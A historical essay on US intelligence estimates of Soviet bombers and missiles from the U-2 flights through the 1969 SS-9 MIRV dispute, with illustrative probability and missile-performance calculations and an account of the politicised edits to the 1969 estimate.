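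The first flight, on 4 July, photographed naval shipyards at Leningrad and several major airfields. On 5 July a second U-2 flew past Moscow and photographed the Fili factory, where the Soviets were building the Bison, and the airfield where they tested it. Two more flights followed on 9 July and another on 10 July. A broken camera shutter ruined most of the film from one of the 9 July flights. The CIA history counts five flights in all, while David counts four. The photographs showed Soviet fighters below, climbing towards the U-2s and falling away. The Soviet government protested on 10 July, and Eisenhower stopped the flights that evening.

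### Nine bases and no Bisons

The Air Force claimed that the Soviets had almost 100 Bisons. Photointerpreters worked on the July film until the end of August. The film covered nine long-range bomber bases and showed no Bisons at any of them. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, later called the pictures "million-dollar" photography.

The CIA history treats this as settling the question. The photographs were strong evidence, but they couldn't rule out a large force elsewhere. If the Soviets had 20 suitable bases and kept all their Bisons at three, photographing nine of the 20 at random would miss all three about 14 percent of the time (11/20 × 10/19 × 9/18). The Bisons' main base was in fact at Engels on the Volga, well east of the July routes.

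Photographs of airfields also couldn't show how many bombers the Soviets would have in 1960, because that depended mainly on the rate of production. In November 1956 the CIA began to issue new, lower figures for Bison production. These also relied on U-2 photographs, so they were not an independent check on the airfield counts. But they concerned how fast the factory would build bombers, the assumption that had contributed most to the forecast.

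The forecasts then fell over about two years. John Eisenhower, the President's son, compared the 1957 and 1958 NIEs for the White House in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, addressed to Andrew Goodpaster, the President's staff secretary.

| Forecast | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, April 1955 | Bisons built by the end of 1957 | 247 |
| Mid-1950s, as *Bomber Gap* reports it | Bisons in service by 1960 | 800 |
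| NIE of 1957 | Heavy bombers and tankers in 1959 | 250–450 |
| NIE of 1958 | Heavy bombers and tankers in 1959 | 100–150 |

*Bomber Gap* (2010), an anonymous online article, is a weak source for the figure of 800. Even if the Soviets had reached and sustained the Air Force's peak rate, they would have had only about 640 Bisons by mid-1960, so the 800 probably included Bears. The article gives a total of 150 Bisons built, and some other published counts are lower. On any of these counts, the 1955 forecast for the end of 1957 was higher than the total number of Bisons ever built.

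The forecasts were wrong about Soviet plans as well as Soviet production. By 1957 production of both Bisons and Bears had fallen short of the previous year's estimate. A year later the agencies judged that Soviet leaders had probably decided, within the past year or so, not to build up their existing heavy bombers quickly. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the Soviets were by then putting their major effort into strategic missiles. The Bison also lacked the range to bomb most of the United States and return, although the 1955 briefing had credited it with reaching as far as a line from Santa Barbara to Duluth. It is hard to know whether Soviet leaders never wanted hundreds of Bisons or gave up the idea when they saw how the aircraft performed.

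Some of the delay in lowering the forecasts was reasonable, because the July flights had covered only part of the western Soviet Union. Secrecy also contributed, because the CIA's security office cleared very few people to see U-2 photographs and barred the information from the agency's publications. Many analysts therefore worked without it. A January 1957 NIE on the threat up to mid-1960 (CIA, 1957) describes the evidence as "incomplete and sometimes even fragmentary".

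### Why Eisenhower kept the evidence secret

The Air Force kept asking for extra B-52s to "catch up" with the Soviets. The White House could now refuse with some confidence, but it could not tell Congress why. When the CIA issued its lower figures in November 1956, some members of Congress suspected that either the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get more money or the White House had ordered lower ones to hold down military spending. Their suspicion was reasonable, since the government had given them two conflicting sets of figures and no evidence for the change.

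Eisenhower could not publish the photographs without admitting that the United States had violated Soviet airspace. His government had answered the Soviet protest by denying that any American "military planes" had flown over the country, which was true only because the pilots were civilians. He told Dulles that Soviet protests were one thing, but "any loss of confidence by our own people would be quite another". He also still hoped that further flights might be possible.

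Secrecy had some value against the Soviets too. They knew about the flights, but they attributed them to a twin-engine Air Force bomber and did not realise that the planes had passed over Moscow and Leningrad. If Eisenhower had released the photographs, the Soviets would have learned how much the camera could capture. Congress knew less about the flights than the Soviet air defence force did. The CIA did not brief the House Armed Services Committee on the U-2 until after the Soviets shot one down in May 1960.

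## How did the missile gap arise, and what closed it?

The "missile gap" was the lead in ICBMs that many Americans expected the Soviet Union to gain around 1960. In late 1957, the agencies began to forecast hundreds of Soviet missiles, even as they were lowering their forecasts of Soviet bombers. In 1960, their forecasts for mid-1961 ranged from 50 to 200 launchers, but the Soviets turned out to have four.

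### The rocket, the satellite and the Gaither report

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful ICBM test. Three weeks earlier, a U-2 searching along a railway in Kazakhstan had photographed the launch site, near Tyuratam, from a distance. On 4 October the Soviets used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

Neither event should have been a complete surprise. According to David, analysts who followed construction at Tyuratam through intercepted radio traffic had written earlier that year that the Soviets might test an ICBM or orbit a satellite within twelve months. But the NIE then in force estimated that a prototype ICBM would not be ready for use until 1960 or 1961, and the test suggested that it would be ready sooner.

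In November 1957 a committee set up by Eisenhower and named after its first chairman, the lawyer H. Rowan Gaither, gave him a secret report on how the country could survive a nuclear war. The committee warned that the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) might soon be almost completely vulnerable to a missile attack on their bases. It urged him to speed up American missile programmes, protect the bombers and build fallout shelters. Eisenhower turned down most of the spending, and newspapers had published the gist of the report by December.

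The committee feared an attack on the bomber bases, for which the Soviets would not need more missiles than the United States had. Estimators thought about 100 would be enough. Albert Wohlstetter of RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, made this case publicly in a January 1959 article. But his colleagues' calculations still depended on a forecast of how many missiles the Soviets would have. Fred Kaplan, a journalist whose chapter on the missile gap Bird and Bird reprint, explains that after 1958 RAND received its estimates only from the Air Force. Its analysts thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against attacks by as few as 150 missiles. They did not know that other agencies would soon forecast 50.

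Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the alarm. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". He was then pressing the Western powers over Berlin and had good reason to exaggerate. But when CIA analysts studied the Soviet statements in June, they accepted the claim about mass production as fact.

### The estimates from 1957 to 1961

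In November 1957 the agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. In a special estimate that December, they judged that the Soviet programme had "an extremely high priority" and also used 500 missiles as their measure of a substantial force. From 1960 they counted launchers, because a missile without one is of little immediate use in a war.

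The table's August 1960 figures come from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* and a CIA paper, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The June 1961 figures come from the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September figures come from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The rest come from Bird and Bird, including the last column, which CIA analysts reconstructed later.

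| Estimate | Forecast for | CIA or agreed text | Air Force | Army and Navy | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov.–Dec. 1957 | end of 1962 | 500 missiles | no separate figure | no separate figure | between 38 and 91 |
| Feb. 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | low end of the range | 4 |
| | mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | low end of the range | 91 |
| Aug. 1960 | mid-1961 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 4 |
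| | mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 4 |
| | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |
| Sept. 1961 | the present | 10–25 | about 50 | no separate figure | 4 (mid-1961) |
| | mid-1963 | 75–125 | about 250 | no separate figure | 91 |

Later accounts sometimes mix up these estimates. Kaplan places the Army and Navy figure of 50 in the February 1960 estimate, although the two services first gave it that August. The website Weapons and Warfare omits the cut to 50–100 in June 1961 and has the estimate falling straight from 140–200 to 10–25 that September.

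### A factory nobody had found

The forecasts were high mainly because they started from what Soviet industry could make. The agreed range in the February 1960 estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), ran from the output of one missile factory to the output of two. An annex to the estimate covers the production, launching facilities and personnel that various ICBM programmes would need, and their total cost.

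A CIA annex to the June 1961 estimate shows how such a calculation worked. Analysts assumed that production had begun in early 1959 and that one large factory could reach a peak of 10 to 15 missiles a month after about 18 months. If output rose steadily, the factory would have made 90 to 135 missiles by mid-1960. A year at the peak rate would add 120 to 180, for a total of 210 to 315. The analysts' own total was 200 to 300. They thought 125 to 200 of these would be left for military use after tests and space launches, which is close to the 140 to 200 launchers forecast in February 1960. Yet nobody had identified the factory, and the analysts knew only that it was probably in the city of Kuybyshev.

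Missile production was also the wrong thing to measure, because the pace of the programme depended on how fast the Soviets could build launch sites. Each site took 18 to 24 months. The first Soviet ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, weighed up to 500,000 pounds, about twice as much as the American Atlas, and had to be moved by rail. Each missile needed at least five large tank cars of fuel and oxidiser, which crews could not leave in it for long. The agencies knew all this by 1961 and agreed that site construction was the constraint.

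US analysts did not know that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had apparently decided to deploy very few SS-6s and wait for a smaller missile. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, the CIA analysts who wrote the agency's history of the missile gap, call this the major flaw in the February 1960 estimate. They also point out that the estimate followed the strongest evidence available, since the Soviets kept testing the SS-6, partly because it was very useful for launching satellites.

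By August 1958 the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, told Allen Dulles that the true number must be much higher. In Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for service, so six tests could not lead to the forecast 100 missiles in a year or two. An interagency committee looked for more tests and found none. It suspected that Lanphier's sources in the Air Force had counted shorter-range missiles. Lanphier was right that six tests were too few to fit the forecast, but the mistake was in the forecast, which was too high.

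The CIA reached that conclusion slowly. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft expected 20 to 30 more tests by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, there had been 15. The panel decided that the Soviets were working at a "deliberate" pace, and the agencies dropped the idea of a crash programme.

The change in the estimates led to an unpleasant Senate hearing in January 1960. Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, had just told Congress that there was no missile gap, because estimates now dealt with what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles answered that the CIA had more evidence about Soviet plans than before. It did have some more, but the new forecast still depended on the capacity of one or two factories, so the method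 had changed less than either Gates or Johnson suggested.

Beliefs about Soviet aims also kept estimates of Soviet missiles high. The Air Force's intelligence chief held that Soviet leaders wanted decisive superiority over the United States and would keep building until they had it. Kaplan argues that in 1957 the Air Force took its forecast of 500 bombers and replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs". The figures match, and the agencies had no solid evidence for 500 missiles. But he also shows that CIA analysts accepted the number, although the CIA bought neither bombers nor missiles. The agencies' shared belief that the Soviet Union was preparing to attack explains this agreement better than the Air Force's budget does.

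### The search for launch sites

If the Soviets were deploying hundreds of ICBMs, there should have been a lot to see. Roland Inlow, who ran missile research in a CIA office, estimated from American experience that a large programme might employ up to 500,000 construction workers. In the spring of 1960 an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected sites and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam. It rated four others possible and none probable, left twelve undecided and rated the rest doubtful or negative.

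U-2 flights could not settle whether a missile gap existed, because they had covered so little of the Soviet Union and Eisenhower had suspended them for 16 months at the height of the dispute. The flight of 1 May 1960 was meant to photograph two suspected missile sites in the north, Plesetsk and Yur'ya, but the Soviets shot the plane down before it reached either one.

Eisenhower had approved a replacement for the U-2 in February 1958, a secret satellite called CORONA that photographed the ground and sent the film back to earth in a capsule. After more than a dozen failures, a mission in August 1960 returned 20 pounds of exposed film, which held more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 overflights together. Its pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, but sharpness mattered less than the area covered when looking for ICBM complexes, which were large, with rail spurs,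 housing and several pairs of launch pads a few miles apart. The August film showed no deployed ICBMs. In December a second successful mission photographed Plesetsk, but the agencies could not yet agree on what was there.

Meanwhile the CIA had gained a source in Moscow, Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence. He made contact with the CIA and the British in August 1960 and first met their officers in April 1961. Over two years he supplied about 5,000 pages of Soviet documents, mostly on military subjects. According to a CIA report of 16 May 1961, he called the missile gap a hoax and said that Khrushchev's great ICBM force hardly existed. He also warned that the Soviets would have many missiles eventually.

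Penkovsky's word was not enough by itself, because he was a new source repeating what senior officers had told him and could not have counted launchers across the whole country. A footnote in the annex to the June estimate contains a very similar report, from an unnamed source who is probably Penkovsky, that claims of "hundreds" of ICBMs were "idle talk". The agreed figure in the main text remained 50 to 100 launchers.

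### What does an empty photograph prove?

By June 1961 the agencies were drawing opposite conclusions from the same failure to find launch sites. The Army and Navy thought that a missile so large and so dependent on railways would have been spotted if the Soviets had deployed it in any numbers, and they put the force at "a few" launchers. The Air Force replied that Soviet secrecy was extreme and large areas were still unphotographed, so the agencies could expect to find only a small part of the programme. The main text of the intelligence estimate left open which explanation was right. It cited reasonably good evidence for two to four complexes, and its assumed total of 10 to 15 was based on a judgment about how many had probably been missed.

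A simple model helps to weigh these positions. Suppose that photographs cover a share f of the area where sites might be, that there are N sites, and that each site is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, independently of the others. The chance that any one site lies outside the photographs is 1 − f, so the chance of seeing none of them is

(1 − f)^N

If f is 0.3 and there are three sites, the chance of an empty search is 0.7³, or 34 percent. With ten sites it is 0.7¹⁰, or just under 3 percent. An empty search is therefore about twelve times as likely with three sites as with ten. An analyst who began by thinking the two numbers equally likely should put the chance of three at 92 percent after an empty search. She learns much less about whether there are three sites or none, because an empty search is only about three times as likely with no sites as with three.

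Soviet planners had a limited choice of sites for the SS-6. It had to be near a railway, and the early version, with a range of about 5,000 nautical miles, could cover much of the United States only from the north-west of the Soviet Union or the Far East. If photography concentrated on railways in those regions, pictures of 30 percent of the land might cover well over 30 percent of the likely sites, and finding no missiles would be stronger evidence against a large deployment. After the Soviets tested a lighter nosecone in 1960, the missile could reach the United States from almost anywhere in the Soviet Union, and the area to search became far larger.

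Other departures from randomness support the Air Force's position. Soviet planners could choose places that foreigners were unlikely to see. They might also build several complexes close together to make supply easier, as the Air Force expected. If ten sites stand in two groups of five, and a photograph shows either a whole group or none of it, the chance of missing all ten is 0.7², or 49 percent. Photointerpreters can also overlook a site on the film. If they recognise only half of the photographed sites, the chance of finding none of ten scattered sites rises from 3 percent to 20 percent (0.85¹⁰).

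So the Air Force could reasonably say that an empty search did not rule out a large force, but it was wrong to refuse to give the search any weight. Its intelligence chief had about 20 suspected areas under study, besides six where he thought the evidence was reasonably good. He wrote that if some of them proved empty, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them", and by that reasoning no number of photographs of empty areas could have lowered his figure.

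The State Department's intelligence chief, Roger Hilsman, raised a different objection. He thought the Soviets probably had 75 to 125 launchers, but he wanted the estimate to also include the largest force the evidence allowed, which he put at 200. The request was sensible, as long as nobody later quoted 200 as the forecast.

### September 1961

That summer CORONA returned much better coverage, and by then the photointerpreters knew what to look for. In the second half of 1959 the Soviets had begun building a new launch area at Tyuratam, which the Americans called Area C. It had a pair of simple pads with no flame pits, and trucks carried the missiles to them from nearby buildings. In the new photographs, interpreters found similar paired pads at Yur'ya, Yoshkar-Ola and Verkhnyaya Salda, and a possible fourth complex near Kostroma. Two of the four had never been on the list of suspected sites,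 and many places on that list turned out to be empty.

All the confirmed missile complexes were still under construction. Analysts concluded from the size of the pads and the pattern of recent tests that the complexes were for a new, smaller missile, which would probably not enter service until the second half of 1962. The photographs therefore closed the gap partly by showing sites that could not yet launch missiles. The agencies now thought they had good coverage of more than half of the areas most likely to contain missile sites, and on 21 September they cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers.

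Analysts built the new forecast for 1963 by counting launch complexes. They could see eight launchers at Yur'ya and assumed the same number at each new complex. The low estimate assumed six complexes under construction and two more by the end of the year, which added 64 launchers to the existing 10, for a total of 74. The high estimate assumed eight under construction and four more, which added 96 launchers to an existing 25, for a total of 121. The published range was 75 to 125, and the actual number in mid-1963 was 91. This was the first forecast in the series to start from observed sites, and the only one whose agreed range for 1963 included the actual number.

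The Air Force still estimated that the Soviets had about 50 launchers. It argued that the SS-6 had been ready for deployment for over 18 months, that engineers could adapt the new pads to fire it, and that an aggressive Soviet foreign policy pointed to a substantial force. The last argument is weak, since Khrushchev had just as much reason to bluster if he had few missiles.

The Army and Navy had been closest on the current number, but they were mistaken about Plesetsk, the only place outside the test range where the Soviets had deployed the SS-6. In June both services had doubted that there were operational ICBMs there, and in September the Navy still thought the evidence pointed against it. The majority had correctly counted Plesetsk as an ICBM site, but had also counted Polyarnyy Ural, where the Soviets had abandoned construction in 1959.

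The same photographs supported the agencies' estimate that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. The agencies had been wrong to think that these missiles were mobile. They had much better evidence on medium-range missiles than on ICBMs, including sightings of equipment and shipments of liquid oxygen. The accuracy of their launcher estimate makes it hard to blame the missile gap on a general habit of exaggeration.

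### From the election to the Gilpatric speech

John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the charge that Eisenhower had let the country fall behind. Official figures gave him some support. The NIE issued that August gave the CIA's figure for Soviet launchers in mid-1961 as 150, and in 1957 the United States had planned to have 65 Atlas missiles by 1961. Democrats in the Senate had heard mostly the higher Air Force figures. Eisenhower distrusted the missile gap because he knew how the bomber gap had collapsed, but he could not prove he was right. CORONA photographed its first ICBM site a month after the election.

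On 6 February 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's new Secretary of Defense, told reporters at a background briefing that he had found no missile gap. They printed the story. Kennedy had won the election partly on the issue of the gap, and the White House said that its review was not finished. McNamara was right, but the intelligence agencies still estimated in June that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. They did not agree on a figure consistent with his statement until September.

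The new estimate arrived during a crisis over Berlin, where the East Germans had begun building the wall in August. According to Weapons and Warfare, American officials had to choose whether to tell Khrushchev that they had seen through his claims, which might make him more careful or make him feel threatened. The public learned the main point anyway on 25 September, when Joseph Alsop, a columnist who had done much to promote the idea of a missile gap, reported that the maximum Soviet force was now "well under 50".

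On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, made the change official in a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. He said that even after a surprise attack the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in a first strike. He did not mention satellites or Penkovsky, who was still supplying documents. Kennedy, who had meanwhile ordered a large missile build-up, wanted to know how the mistake had happened. In the spring of 1963 he asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, for a history of the missile gap.

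## What could radar and telemetry settle, and why not the SS-9 dispute?

By the mid-1960s American analysts could count Soviet ICBM launchers well from satellite photographs, but a photograph of a silo shows very little about the missile inside. They estimated a missile's range, payload and accuracy mainly by tracking its test flights with radar and recording the telemetry. In 1969 these methods showed that the largest Soviet ICBM, the SS-9, was dropping three warheads in a pattern, but not whether the Soviets could aim each warhead at a different American silo. The Nixon administration was telling the Senate that they could, and that the United States therefore needed a missile defence.

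### Following a test flight

From 1955 an American radar near Diyarbakir, in south-eastern Turkey, tracked missiles as they rose from Kapustin Yar, the Soviet test range near the Volga. ICBMs flew from Tyuratam in Kazakhstan to the Kamchatka peninsula or the Pacific beyond it. From about 1960 a radar on Shemya, near the western end of the Aleutians, tracked their warheads as they came down.

After the engines stop, gravity is almost the only force on a warhead until it re-enters the atmosphere, so analysts could use its radar track to calculate where it had come from and where it would land. They could also estimate its weight from how sharply the air slowed it, if they had some idea of its size and shape.

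Listening posts in northern Iran recorded telemetry from Tyuratam, but the Earth's curvature blocked the signal at the start of each flight. A signal travelling in a straight line reaches a post at distance d only once the missile has climbed to about d²/2R, where R is the Earth's radius (3,960 miles). For a post 650 miles away, that height is 53 miles, by which time the first stage may have nearly finished burning. A post on a mountain could pick up the signal somewhat sooner. Aircraft and ships near Kamchatka covered the end of the flight. In the 1969 study that Clarence Smith cites, only 1 percent of the intercepted material concerned the performance of Soviet missiles.

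### From unlabelled traces to a payload

The analysts, many of them at the CIA's missile analysis centre, first had to work out what each telemetry channel measured. They could recognise some by their shape. A reading that jumps at ignition and then stays level is probably engine pressure, and one that falls steadily until the engine stops is probably the fuel level. Acceleration rises throughout the burn, because the thrust stays the same while the missile gets lighter. Analysts could check that channel against the speed measured by radar.

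Acceleration was especially useful. Suppose a stage starts with mass m₀, its thrust F is steady and it burns q kilograms of fuel a second. An instrument on board, which does not sense gravity, then records an acceleration a after t seconds, where

1/a = (m₀ − qt)/F

If a missile's engine produces a constant thrust F and burns a constant mass q of propellant each second, then 1/a, where a is the acceleration due to thrust, falls by q/F each second. F/q is the speed of the exhaust, which helps to identify the fuel.

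In an invented example, a missile's last stage accelerates at 12.5 metres per second squared at first and at 50 after 180 seconds. The inverse of the acceleration falls from 0.08 to 0.02. Dividing the 180 seconds by that drop of 0.06 gives an exhaust speed of 3,000 metres per second, and the fall to a quarter of the initial value means the stage has burned three-quarters of its starting mass. But a 60-ton stage and a 6-ton stage could both produce these accelerations. Analysts need one absolute quantity from another source, such as the size of the fuel tanks, which they might estimate from a missile in a parade. If the tanks hold 45 tons, the stage, including its payload, weighed 60 tons at the start and 15 at the end, and its thrust was 750,000 newtons. If the empty stage weighs 9 tons, the payload is 6 tons. An error of one ton in the weight of the empty stage changes the payload estimate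 by one ton, or 17 percent.

Accuracy was harder to determine because the Americans did not know where the Soviets had aimed. Ten warheads that land close together show that a missile is consistent, but all ten could be a mile from the target. The guidance channels in the telemetry gave some idea of how good the instruments were. In the 1969 NIE on Soviet attack forces, US analysts were confident they would notice an effort to improve accuracy, but thought they probably could not say exactly how accurate the missile had become. K. Wayne Smith (1970) sent extracts from the estimate to Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, in *SS-9 Tests*.

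### Why accuracy matters more than yield

The usual measure of a warhead's power against a silo is

K = Y^(2/3)/C²

Y is the yield in megatons (millions of tons of TNT). C is the miss distance in nautical miles, measured as the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads fall. The distance at which a blast can crush a silo grows with the cube root of the yield, so the area in which it can do so grows with Y^(2/3). The area over which the warheads scatter grows with C². K is proportional to the area in which the blast can crush a silo divided by the area of scatter.

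Doubling the yield therefore multiplies K by 1.6, while halving the miss distance multiplies it by four. Getting the same fourfold gain from yield alone would require a warhead eight times as powerful.

| Payload | Miss distance | K of each warhead |
|---|---|---|
| One warhead of 15 megatons | 0.5 | 24 |
| Three warheads of 5 megatons | 0.5 | 12 |
| Three warheads of 5 megatons | 0.25 | 47 |

The yield commonly quoted for each of the SS-9's three warheads was five megatons. If such a warhead destroys any silo within 0.6 nautical miles and its errors follow the usual bell curve, its chance of destroying a silo is 1 − 0.5^((0.6/C)²), where C is the median miss distance in nautical miles. Halving C from 0.5 to 0.25 raises that chance from 63 to 98 percent, while doubling the yield at a C of 0.5 raises it only to about 80 percent.

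The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. If the Soviets had 300 SS-9s with one warhead each, they could destroy at most 300 Minutemen. If each SS-9 carried three separately aimed warheads (a MIRV) and none failed, the Soviets could expect to destroy about 570 at a miss distance of 0.5, or 880 at 0.25. But if the three warheads could only fall around a single target (an MRV), dividing the payload made the SS-9 a worse weapon against silos, because each warhead was weaker. So the Americans needed to know both how accurate the SS-9 was and whether its warheads could be aimed separately.

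The 1969 estimators thought better guidance might reduce the SS-9's miss distance to about 0.4. To reach 0.25, the Soviets would need new guidance and new re-entry vehicles (the shells that carry warheads down through the air), which the estimators did not expect before 1972. Going from 0.4 to 0.25 has the same effect on K as making the warhead four times as powerful.

### Seven tests, two readings

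American analysts had expected the Soviets to build an MRV first. *Soviet Multiple Re-entry Vehicles* (1965), from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), predicted a "shotgun" payload aimed at one target, followed by separately aimed warheads. The Americans had taken the same route. According to Time's *Busload of Megatons*, some of their Polaris submarine missiles already carried MRVs. The more advanced American MIRV worked like a bus with its own engine and guidance, which released its warheads above one target after another.

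The Soviets first tested the SS-9 with three warheads on 23 August 1968, and had run seven such tests by 22 May 1969. Each re-entry vehicle weighed about 4,000 pounds. In every test, the three vehicles fell unguided after the missile released them, so the release mechanism was certainly not an American-style bus.

Laird and his analysts argued that the Soviets did not need a bus. The three warheads always landed in a similar pattern, which he called a "footprint", and its size was close to the spacing of silos in a Minuteman field. If Soviet engineers could adjust the pattern's size, shape and direction before release, they could land the three warheads on three silos. Very small adjustments would be enough, because the silos were only a few miles apart and, at ICBM range, changing a warhead's forward speed by one foot per second moves its impact by roughly a nautical mile.

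The intelligence chiefs of DIA, the Navy and the Air Force found this the "more plausible explanation" and listed their reasons in a footnote to the 1969 NIE:

- The SS-9 was the Soviet Union's most accurate ICBM.
- Its designers had clearly tried to lose as little accuracy as possible when they added the extra warheads.
- Separate aiming would multiply the force, and with only three warheads each would still be powerful enough to destroy a silo.
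- The footprint matched the silo spacing, although the tests had not shown the necessary variations.

The first and third points are about what would make sense for the Soviets to build, and would have applied before any test. Only the second and fourth came from watching the flights. The match in size is suggestive, but a fixed pattern can't fit silos at different distances and angles.

The Army's intelligence chief did not sign this footnote, although he signed a neighbouring one on missile accuracy. The Army ran the missile defence that the SS-9 was supposed to justify, so it had more to gain than any other service if the SS-9 was judged to carry MIRVs.

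CIA analysts read the tests as those of a simple MRV, and they could explain why the Soviets might want one. Nike-Zeus, an earlier American missile defence design, had interceptors with small warheads that needed to physically destroy each incoming warhead, so three warheads would have been effective against it. The Soviets must have started work on the MRV several years before the tests, when Nike-Zeus was the defence they knew about.

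The main text of the NIE was less certain than either side. It admitted that the release mechanism seemed more sophisticated than a simple MRV required. Performance had also differed very slightly between tests. If the differences were deliberate, the Soviets were working towards aiming each warhead separately, and if they were random, the system was probably an MRV. Radar and telemetry recorded the differences but could not show whether engineers had intended them. The text concluded that the agencies could not "estimate with confidence" which kind of system it was.

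The Americans knew that seeing the Soviets test large changes in the warheads' pattern would settle the dispute. The Soviets would have to test such changes before relying on an adjustable pattern, and the Americans would probably see them. If the Soviets had such a system and tried a clearly different pattern in one test out of four, the chance of seeing none in seven tests would be 0.75⁷, or 13 percent. Seeing none therefore makes an MRV more likely but far from certain, especially as designers may leave the hardest tests until last.

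### Safeguard in the Senate

When President Nixon took office in January 1969, he was surprised to learn that the Soviets had reached rough strategic parity, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its *Foreign Relations of the United States* volume on these years. In March he announced Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. Unlike his predecessor's version, Sentinel, which was meant to defend cities, Safeguard would first defend Minuteman silos, so its supporters had to show that something threatened the silos.

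Laird told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the SS-9 did. *Pro and Con on the 'Modified' ABM*, a 1969 magazine article in the CIA's files, describes televised hearings in two committees and reports that Armed Services asked Laird friendly questions.

 

In *Intelligence Production During The Helms Regime*, Russell Jack Smith (1995) recalls that in March he warned Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, that Laird had claimed abilities for the SS-9 that the CIA's data did not support. Smith headed the CIA's analysts at the time, so he was a party to the dispute.

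Laird was more careful in private. On 18 April the Soviets fired a three-warhead SS-9 into the Pacific. Four of their ships had formed a large rectangle to observe it, and an American destroyer was inside. Laird (1969), in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon*, reported a range of at least 4,700 nautical miles, enough to reach five or all six of the Minuteman wings but not the big cities on either coast. That range fits a weapon meant for silos, but the heavier payload alone also explains it. Laird wrote that the Soviets had entered "another advanced phase" of testing, but did not claim that they could aim the warheads separately.

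In early June Helms told his deputies that people were accusing CIA officers of undercutting Laird at Georgetown cocktail parties. He ordered that none of them take a public position on the ABM. On 12 June the agency chiefs approved an update to the previous year's NIE, and its contents soon reached the press. The newspaper report *Soviet Nuclear Intentions* said the agencies agreed that the Soviet build-up fell short of a first-strike capability, meaning the ability to destroy so many American missiles that the United States could not retaliate effectively. According to Russell Jack Smith, however, the update was full of dissenting footnotes.

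Kissinger then called in the CIA. The U.S. Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, found that he and his staff made clear that they thought the missile was a MIRV, and that they asked for more evidence for the CIA's view. Abbot Smith, the chairman of the Board of National Estimates, reordered the paper and added arguments on both sides, but kept its conclusion. He told the other agencies that nobody had asked him to change an estimate. Three Board members later told the committee that they saw nothing improper in the request, but had taken it as a subtle attempt to change the judgment. The request could have been both proper and an attempt at influence, because it is reasonable to ask for evidence even when hoping that the evidence is weak.

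Laird had some reason to distrust the CIA. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* admits that estimators in the 1960s underestimated future Soviet ICBM launcher numbers by about as much as their predecessors had overestimated them. James Schlesinger, who later headed both the CIA and the Pentagon, told the Church Committee that analysts had expected the Soviets to stop at 1,000 ICBMs because the Americans had. But poor forecasts of missile numbers are little evidence of how well the CIA could interpret a flight test.

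In August, one Senate amendment to stop Safeguard failed on a 50–50 tie, and Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against the amendment.

### The paragraph that Helms removed

The full NIE for 1969 came up for approval a few weeks after the vote. The Board's draft included a paragraph on Soviet aims, which called it "highly unlikely" that the Soviets would try for a first-strike capability in the period it covered. The drafters gave these reasons:

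- The cost, on top of other military spending, would be prohibitive.
- The Soviets would think it impossible to build forces that could counter American missiles, bombers and submarines together.
- They would expect the United States to notice the attempt and match it.

Laird sent Helms written comments that focused on this paragraph, and one of Laird's assistants also told Helms that it contradicted the Secretary's public position. Helms removed the paragraph on 4 September, and the State Department's representative then restored it as a footnote. Russell Jack Smith identifies the representative as Thomas Hughes, but the extracts that K. Wayne Smith attached list George Denney, the acting head of State's intelligence bureau, among the dissenters.

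The participants disagreed about how much this mattered. William Baroody, Laird's assistant, told the Church Committee he was fairly confident that he had not pressed Helms to delete any particular paragraph. Helms testified, "I don't really see an issue here." He thought it was wrong to assume that the CIA had all the wisdom and that everyone else's views were political pressure. Abbot Smith said the point appeared elsewhere in the estimate, but he called the episode almost a turning point and wondered whether he should have resigned.

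Helms had a fair point about the subject matter. The paragraph was a judgment about Soviet intentions, based on what the drafters thought a sensible Soviet leader would conclude, and no radar could confirm it. He had also backed his analysts on the MRV question, where they had data. But the Pentagon could have recorded its disagreement in a footnote. Helms instead deleted the paragraph, which turned the Board's own view into a State Department dissent, so readers of the main text could not tell that the CIA's estimators held it. He deleted it because it embarrassed a Cabinet member, and nobody had produced new evidence against it. This was politicization, though a mild case. The deletion came too late to affect the Senate's August vote on Safeguard.

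The quarrel also changed how the agencies wrote estimates. Kissinger asked for the evidence behind each judgment on Soviet weapons. The estimates became long and technical, and in March 1971 Nixon sent Helms a letter of commendation for the latest one.

### What the SS-9 proved to be

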